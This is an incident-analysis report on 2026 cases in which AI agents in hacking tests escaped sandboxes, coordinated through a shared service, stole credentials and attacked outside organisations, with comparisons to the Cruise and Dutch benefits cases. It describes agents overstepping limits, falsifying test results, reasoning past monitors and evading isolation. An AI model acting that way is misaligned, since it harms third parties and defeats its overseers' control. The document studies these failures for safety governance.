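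That requirement would be reasonable when an AI system harms outsiders or escapes its developer's control, because the public has a stake in the answer, but it would be excessive for a €60,000 refund fraud. The retailer's internal auditors can handle that, as long as none of them reports to the head of payments, who let the agent answer phone calls without a release gate.

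## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, control by control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August technical report gives the times of many events to the minute, so each control can be given one of the five verdicts, from "absent" to "worked".

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. They got around both restrictions through a shared internal service that the sandboxes could reach. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to pass.

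From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared service, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all.

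### Who knew what, and when

All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service | An internal team, which sees disallowed internet access and messages between agents at about this time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff, who trace it to ExploitGym agents and advise that the run need not stop |
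| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the service | The responders and their leaders, but the leaders are unaware of the agents' message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | As on 5 July |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from a Hugging Face server | Nobody at OpenAI |
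| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data | Nobody at OpenAI suspects its own agents |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
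| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | Security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same stolen credentials | Both companies |

The alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first sighting, and responders took another 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. A faster response that day would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack on it had ended six days earlier. To protect Hugging Face, responders needed to act in the 46 days between the first sighting and the first theft of its secrets.

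The five-and-a-half-hour delay did matter to OpenAI. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, which allows up to an hour from alert to pause, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before that theft. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay was spent deciding to stop the tests and how much was spent stopping them, but staff didn't immediately link the alert to ExploitGym, so they probably spent part of the afternoon working out what to stop.

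None of OpenAI's controls ended the attack on Hugging Face. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face then closed off what was left.

### The boundary

The sandbox had to keep agents off the internet and away from one another, and these two jobs deserve separate verdicts.

The barrier against internet access was in place but failed. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the shared service, which had its own access for legitimate reasons.

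OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they were not isolated. The first message board did not depend on any security flaw. The agents wrote to the shared service with a credential that OpenAI had given all of them for ordinary work, and Wijk and colleagues note that the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had not given these agents a tool for talking to one another, and it apparently assumed that this was enough to isolate them.

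The shared service was therefore a common-cause failure, because it gave agents a way out and let the first agent that found one share it with the others. Without the messages, each agent would have had to find its own route, and far fewer would probably have reached Hugging Face.

### Monitoring

The security tool raised a correct alert on 27 June, and the run continued. That alert worked but nobody acted on it.

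The tool's record in July is harder to judge. OpenAI's account mentions no alert in the eleven and a half days between 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and 19 July. If the tool covered the activity and missed it, the verdict is "applied and failed", and OpenAI needs better detection rules. If it didn't cover the activity, OpenAI needs more sensors. OpenAI hasn't said which happened, but it is now adding sensors and setting a common monitoring baseline across its research systems, which suggests that coverage was patchy.

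OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that monitors that read agents' reasoning covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The 99.9% coverage that OpenAI reported in March counted only internal coding traffic, so it did not measure coverage of hacking tests.

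OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff discovered the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

### Escalation

By the end of June, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board: the team that noticed it in late May and the on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June. On 5 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it, so they were making the decision without information they needed and others at OpenAI already had.

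OpenAI has not explained what the first team did with its discovery. In late May, the company most likely had no suitable escalation path. It had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but is still developing severity triggers for agents' behaviour. A team that saw something odd but harmless may not have been required to tell anyone.

An escalation path was in place on 27 June, but it failed. The alert reached people who investigated it, correctly identified the source, and advised against stopping.

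This may have looked less like a mistake on the day than it does in hindsight. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so scanning a network could have passed for the test working as planned. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the on-call staff knew agents had gained administrator access the evening before. Judging them fairly would require the alert they saw and the guidance they had, and OpenAI has published neither.

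Even so, the staff had established that agents were using an internal service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test. That was enough to justify a pause without knowing what came later. Under the 30-minute rule, they would also have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the alert was correct.

OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying blog post on the same day, and its judgement differs slightly between them. It wrote in the report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have" done so.

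### The decision to restart

On 5 July, responders took the shared service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws they had found. They also reported the main flaw to the service's developer. The rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, but agents got out by another route a day and a half later.

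OpenAI does not describe any test of whether agents could still escape, or say who approved the restart. If someone reviewed the repairs and judged them sufficient, the gate was applied and failed, but if the tests resumed without review once the service was running, there was no gate. OpenAI now plans to clarify who may approve "restoration" after an incident, so this was probably unclear at the time.

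The server repair also could not remove habits that the model behind the attack had learned in training. That model had been in training while the message board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI later found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using tools they were not meant to use. The model therefore brought these habits into the July tests. The leaders who handled the incident could hardly have accounted for this, because they didn't know about the message board.

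A limited trial restart, with someone watching outgoing traffic for two or three days, would have had a reasonable chance of exposing the remaining gap, because agents regained internet access through a new route within about a day of the tests resuming. With fewer agents, the route might have taken longer to appear.

The decision to restart has the most direct link to the harm of any decision in the timeline. The attack came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July, so without the restart it would not have happened that week. But the missing test mattered more than the date, because restarting a fortnight later with the same repairs could have led to the same result.

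### The safeguards switched off for the test

When customers use OpenAI's models, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and a second model reviews risky actions. OpenAI deliberately did not apply these safeguards to the agents in this test because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do.

That reason is sound for the classifiers, which would have blocked the test itself. It is weaker for the instructions and the reviewer. An agent can attack its assigned program while obeying an instruction to leave everything else alone. The restriction might even improve the measurement, because if an agent cheats, testers learn little about whether it could have solved the task.

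After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In some experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. In preliminary tests, the reviewer model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tried.

A hundredfold reduction would not necessarily have prevented the attack. As a rough estimate, it would have cut the number of agents taking part from 700 to seven, and a single agent found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face. The actual number might have been lower, since agents recruited one another and a smaller group would have recruited fewer. The instructions would have made an attack less likely and a large one much less likely, but the boundary would still have been needed to stop any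 agents that attempted one.

Several of these gaps seem to come from the same distinction between research and products. OpenAI treated internal tests as separate from its products, so the tests ran without the instructions, the reviewer and the classifiers, and the reasoning monitors didn't cover them. One of the company's most dangerous activities therefore depended almost entirely on its sandbox.

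### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI's claim that its current reasoning monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach is plausible on timing. If the breach began when agents obtained the first secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had been back on the internet since 00:06 on 8 July, so the monitors would have had 52 hours to detect a problem. If staff had responded to the page within 30 minutes by pausing the tests, the tests would have stopped by 05:08 on 10 July, four and a half hours before an agent shared the 14 sets of exposed Hugging Face credentials that other agents later used.

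The monitors would also have had many chances to catch the agents. More than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Even if a monitor had only a one in ten chance of catching each agent, it would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all 50, assuming the misses were independent. The misses wouldn't be fully independent, because the agents ran on a few similar models and often reasoned alike. But many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. As the attack approached, one agent described in its reasoning the use of a leaked credential against an outside company and added, "This is arguably unauthorized."

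Wijk and colleagues saw falsified parts in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small tests within otherwise genuine records, though the researchers could not rule out having missed more. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded false results. Either way, a monitor that reads reasoning has a better chance of detecting falsification than one that sees only actions, because the agents generally didn't try to disguise their reasoning.

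The evidence for the claim is still weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI tuned the monitors on this incident before testing them on it. OpenAI could run a fairer test by using the 7 July versions of the monitors on the same records. That would show what extending their coverage alone would have achieved.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters more than usual because the monitor has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If it wrongly paged staff about 1 in 1,000 agents, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms. Staff might start to dismiss all pages, especially in the first hours, when only a few agents were misbehaving.

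Paging staff also doesn't stop anything by itself, as the alert on 27 June showed. Monitoring would probably have warned OpenAI in time, but whether the warning would have prevented the attack depends on the 30-minute rule and on staff following it when a pause is expensive.

### The repairs

| Control | Verdict | OpenAI's repair | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier to the internet | Applied and failed | The shared service removed from this environment; virtual machines for risky code; two separate network barriers | Test agents fail to get out, even with one barrier switched off |
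| Isolation between agents | Absent | Training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions; fewer shared services | Agents ignore planted messages from other agents |
| Security tool | Worked but not acted on in June; unclear in July | More sensors and tripwires | Staff detect a planted intrusion within minutes |
| Reasoning monitors | Present but not applied | Required whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations | A coverage figure that includes tests; detection of cases nobody used to tune the monitors |
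| Escalation | Probably absent in May; applied and failed in June | Severity triggers; the 30-minute rule | Unannounced drills during a hacking test |
| Restart decision | Absent, or applied and failed | Clearer authority to approve restarts; conditions for each type of work | A record of restarts that somebody refused |
| Production safeguards | Present but not applied | Conditions on prompts and monitoring before work resumes | A repeat of ExploitGym with no attacks outside the task |

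The fixes correspond fairly well to the verdicts on the controls. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying increasingly risky methods, which addresses a cause that no control would remove.

OpenAI's plan lists several items under "Changes made" that are still in development, including the severity triggers and the software for halting tests across the company. The public version gives no owner, deadline or pass mark for these items. OpenAI may have set these internally, but outsiders can't check whether the work is late.

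### The outside investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research carried out the independent investigation. They had expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

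They needed that access because there was far too much material to read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not question the other, the internal model that drove most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the first sighting and the alert on 19 July. The investigation therefore confirms the scale of the attack but none of the verdicts on OpenAI's controls, which rest on the company's own account. OpenAI had the security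 company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

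Wijk and colleagues partly concede the LessWrong critic's complaint that these terms were too restrictive. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. But they stand by their conclusions and consider the investigation a strong precedent.

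Their defence is partly reasonable. OpenAI had no obligation to let them in, and their cooperative approach got them much better data on the second and third visits. The counts of agents and messages are also unlikely to depend on how cooperative that approach was. The objection to the scope is stronger. The public still has no independent account of why staff let the run continue on 27 June or who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, and a company has little reason to volunteer to answer those questions.

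### What has emerged since August

The Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*).

*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations by late September. Agents had bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials and posted material on other people's sites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". In 53 cases, they had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI had most of this content removed and was working to remove the rest.

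In August, OpenAI had said that the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data. The image cases don't directly contradict that statement, because they came to light in the wider review of OpenAI's research systems, but they do show how little the statement covered.

Agents also read US Census data using public keys and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this count includes only notices sent by 26 September.

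In its page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it has found. It first understood the attack mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This change affects who should respond, because a security team can close a hole in a server, as OpenAI's did on 5 July, without investigating why agents were looking for one.

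OpenAI expects the review to take months and is working backwards from July, one month at a time. If OpenAI finds that somebody noticed the behaviour before 26 May, which is possible, the figure of 54 days will be too low. The older cases could also provide a better test of the new monitors if OpenAI runs the monitors on each month's records before its engineers study what happened.

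## Four other incidents, judged the same way

Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models, like OpenAI's, had attacked real systems during tests. It later discovered that a Claude model had sent the police a false tip about a murder. Two older cases, a robotaxi collision in San Francisco and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, involve different technology but some of the same failures.

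### Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began its search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the earliest to April, so no one at the company had noticed it for at least 12 weeks. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

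Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden data. Irregular, an outside partner, built the tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
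- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI's own security software removed it about an hour later. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

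The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a batch that also had internet access. Anthropic found that batch in August while collecting records for METR, and it contained a fourth case, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. The model then went onto the internet, gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

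The network was not isolated. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had no barrier to defeat, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. The most urgent fix is therefore to check network isolation before every run. The task also lacked limits, since the prompts described the network falsely and did not restrict where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic now asks its partners to state such limits as instructions.

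Anthropic had live monitoring and the safeguards that customers get, but applied neither. It generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards, and it had switched off the safeguards to measure what the models could do. That left little protection beyond the configuration of the test environment. In the January case, the run ended only because it reached its computing budget, a limit presumably meant mainly to control costs.

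The first review of past runs failed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to read. This search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that it missed none, because a search that detects only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about all four before the wider search began.

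### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up for the incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its evidence was largely the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation.

Anthropic revised this on 9 September. It still held that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, in which a model is willing to keep trying to solve the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have relied only on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

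The new evidence came partly from resampling, or restarting a model from a point in the record, often after editing what it sees. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that read the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore recognise the signs when it had no task to finish.

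The reruns reversed the apparent ranking of the models. In July, Opus 4.7 looked worst because it had continued after recognising a real target, and the research model looked best because it had stopped. But the research model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. Investigators who read only the original record can easily mistake one lucky run for good judgement. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now considers Mythos 5 the most worrying of the three.

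Anthropic also tested whether one of its offline monitors would have caught the incidents. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, the monitor caught the harm only because the model had written about it in its reasoning. These results are a reason to run monitors with and without access to the reasoning side by side.

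A governance gate had failed before any of this. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. A difference too small to distinguish from chance doesn't show that two versions are equally safe, especially when the tests contain nothing like the situation that later causes harm. Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

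METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so for now the September explanation, like the one in July, is Anthropic's own. METR has released other work on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a document from August, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the October assessment, so a published investigation of the incidents could also have large gaps.

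### The false homicide tip

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The website gave no description, and Claude had invented the sighting.

Anthropic had set Claude to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, includes the fake murder tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's report gives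 the date it told the police as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The written instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The rule against destructive git commands at PocketOS had a similar gap.

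There was no enforced limit. Anthropic could have used stored copies of web pages, or a browser tool that can fill in forms but cannot submit them. Better instructions alone might not have been enough. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step.

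The hazard was foreseeable because the test chose its pages at random. If 1 page in 10,000 has a form that goes to an emergency service or the police, a test that visits 50,000 pages will reach about five of them. The designers could have assumed that some would turn up, even though they could not have predicted which ones.

It is unclear whether no monitor covered this test or one did and missed the tip, and the fix depends on which happened. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case in its report when tested, but the developers already knew those cases.

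The police's spam filter caught the tip, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Claude had left the name and contact fields empty, which may have helped the filter catch it. Anthropic's controls did not contribute to this outcome. A more complete form might have sent detectives looking for a witness who did not exist, or given a grieving family false hope.

Escalation worked, but slowly. After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. It says it informed the police as soon as it completed its technical review. But the police needed only the website and the date to find the tip in their own records, so Anthropic could have called them on the first day and explained the cause later. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.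 This boundary is drastic but sensible while the monitoring remains unproven.

### The Cruise robotaxi collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

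The companies' boards hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024. The engineering consultancy Exponent did the technical analysis. It found that the taxi had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software was meant to move the vehicle out of traffic after a minor side impact. The woman's legs were in a camera's view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

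The control that decided what to do after a collision was therefore applied and failed. Pulling over is a safety measure, but here it caused further injury because the software's model of the situation was wrong. Remote staff could not have prevented this, since the dragging lasted only a few seconds.

Cruise staff obtained video of the dragging overnight, and Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Yet Cruise's statements to the press described the taxi's hard braking and left out the dragging. In its meetings with officials, Cruise planned to play the video without commentary. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise's early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety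 regulator, also left it out.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. Either way, a company that knows the most important fact about an accident should state it in words.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive regulators. The firm was working for the companies it was investigating. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. In November, it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

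The internal reporting worked, but Cruise did not act on the reports. Its taxis kept carrying passengers with the same software until the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. Without waiting to understand every detail, Cruise could have changed how its vehicles responded to a collision, or at least programmed them to stay still after any impact with a person.

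A release gate based on mileage would probably have missed the fault. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November, it estimated that without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that such a fault occurs less than once in 10 million miles takes about 30 million miles with no occurrence. Cruise's driverless fleet had covered about five million. If someone had listed a person under the vehicle as a hazard, a simulated test of it could have exposed the fault much sooner.

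### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. It treated many of them as fraudsters when they had made only small errors or none. The government resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

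From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The system lacked a limit on the model's inputs, since nothing in the software blocked the unlawful use of data.

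The authority used human review, but it failed. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff who checked a high-scoring application were not told why the model had selected it. They knew only that a computer had flagged the family as suspicious, so they had a reason to look for errors but no way to question the score. The authority could have mixed in randomly chosen applications without labelling them, to see whether staff treated the flagged families more harshly.

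The tax authority received several clear warnings. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of parents who used a particular childminding agency, before examining each family's case. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards these parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August in a report on 232 of the families. Neither warning led to compensation or a general stop. A government advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner publicly recommended compensation in November 2019, 32 months after Palmen's memo. The verdict on these warnings is "worked but not acted on".

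Parents who appealed to the courts did little better, because until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, supported the authority's strict reading of the law. Under that reading, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and could not prove it had paid €600 of its share might have to repay all €12,000. The authority also refused an affordable repayment plan to parents it considered deliberately or grossly negligent.

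The model therefore caused only part of the harm. It was used to select families for checks, and the selection was unfair because it relied on nationality. Once someone found an error, the law and the way officials and judges applied it determined what happened to the family. Without the model, the families from the 2014 case would still have lost their benefits, because officials had selected them through their childminding agency. The model would still have discriminated if the authority had reclaimed only the amount in doubt, but flagged families would have faced much smaller bills.

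Policy also affected how officials measured success. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's 2020 report, described how the extra money for fighting fraud had to pay for itself through recovered benefits. A wrongful recovery could therefore look like a good result. The report criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts, and a parliamentary inquiry published in February 2024 also found that all three branches of the state had failed. A more accurate model would have left most of this unchanged.

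### The four incidents compared

| | Anthropic's security tests | Homicide tip | Cruise collision | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Absent: open internet connection and no limit on targets | Absent in software; the written rules did not cover forms | Applied and failed: the taxi moved with a person underneath | Absent: nothing kept nationality out of the model |
| Monitoring | Present but not applied: mostly samples, read afterwards | Unclear: not applied, or applied and failed | Worked: staff had the full video overnight | Applied and failed: wrongful recoveries could count as success |
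| Human review of single actions | Absent | Absent | Absent, and too slow to have helped | Applied and failed: reviewers did not know the reasons for a score |
| Escalation and stopping | Worked once staff knew: tests stopped the same day | Worked, but the police waited at least nine days | Worked but not acted on: 22 more days on the road | Worked but not acted on: 32 months from internal memo to public recommendation |
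| Governance gate | Applied and failed: a less cautious version of Mythos 5 passed | Absent or failed: nobody ruled out submitting forms to live sites | Applied and failed: no test exposed the fault | Absent or failed: the model went into use with an unlawful indicator |
| Outside check | PyPI removed the package | The police's spam filter caught the tip | The state suspended the permits | The Ombudsman gave a correct warning |

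Two failures recur. In both Anthropic cases, as at PocketOS, a limit was only stated in words when software should have enforced it, and that needs an engineering fix. At Cruise and in the Netherlands, the organisation had the information it needed and carried on, as OpenAI did after its alert in June. This second failure calls for someone with the authority to stop the system and no reason to fear using it, which a better monitor would not have provided.

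Outsiders also did much to limit the harm. PyPI and the Philadelphia police had no arrangement with Anthropic, and Cruise's taxis stayed on the road until a regulator intervened.

The first public explanation was unreliable in two of the cases. Cruise left out a fact it knew, while Anthropic drew too strong a conclusion from what its models had written and later corrected itself. The faults are very different, but either could lead an organisation to fix the wrong thing.

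### Why these cases cannot give failure rates

The table can make monitoring look less effective than it is, because incidents become public mostly when controls fail. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests, the boundary fails in 100 of them, and a monitor stops 90 of those before any harm occurs. Outsiders who hear only about the other ten would conclude that the monitor always fails, although its failure rate is 10%.

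The incident count is also incomplete. Anthropic's count rose from three to four after it found a batch of records by chance, and nobody knows how many other companies have looked as hard. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look more dangerous than one that does neither.

Even a correct count of incidents is hard to interpret without a denominator. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Its wider search found seven among 481 million records, or about 1 in 69 million, but most of those records had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a separate test by AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access. In Anthropic's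 later simulation of an impossible hacking task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, although the simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour.

None of these figures is a general failure rate for Claude. The lowest mostly count runs where the model had no opportunity to do harm, and the highest come from situations that may be rare in ordinary use. The seven runs in the four incidents also came from tests by the same partner and shared an open connection, so they are closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

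Knowing the number of miles driven makes a single accident only slightly more informative about the accident rate. One collision in Cruise's five million driverless miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.
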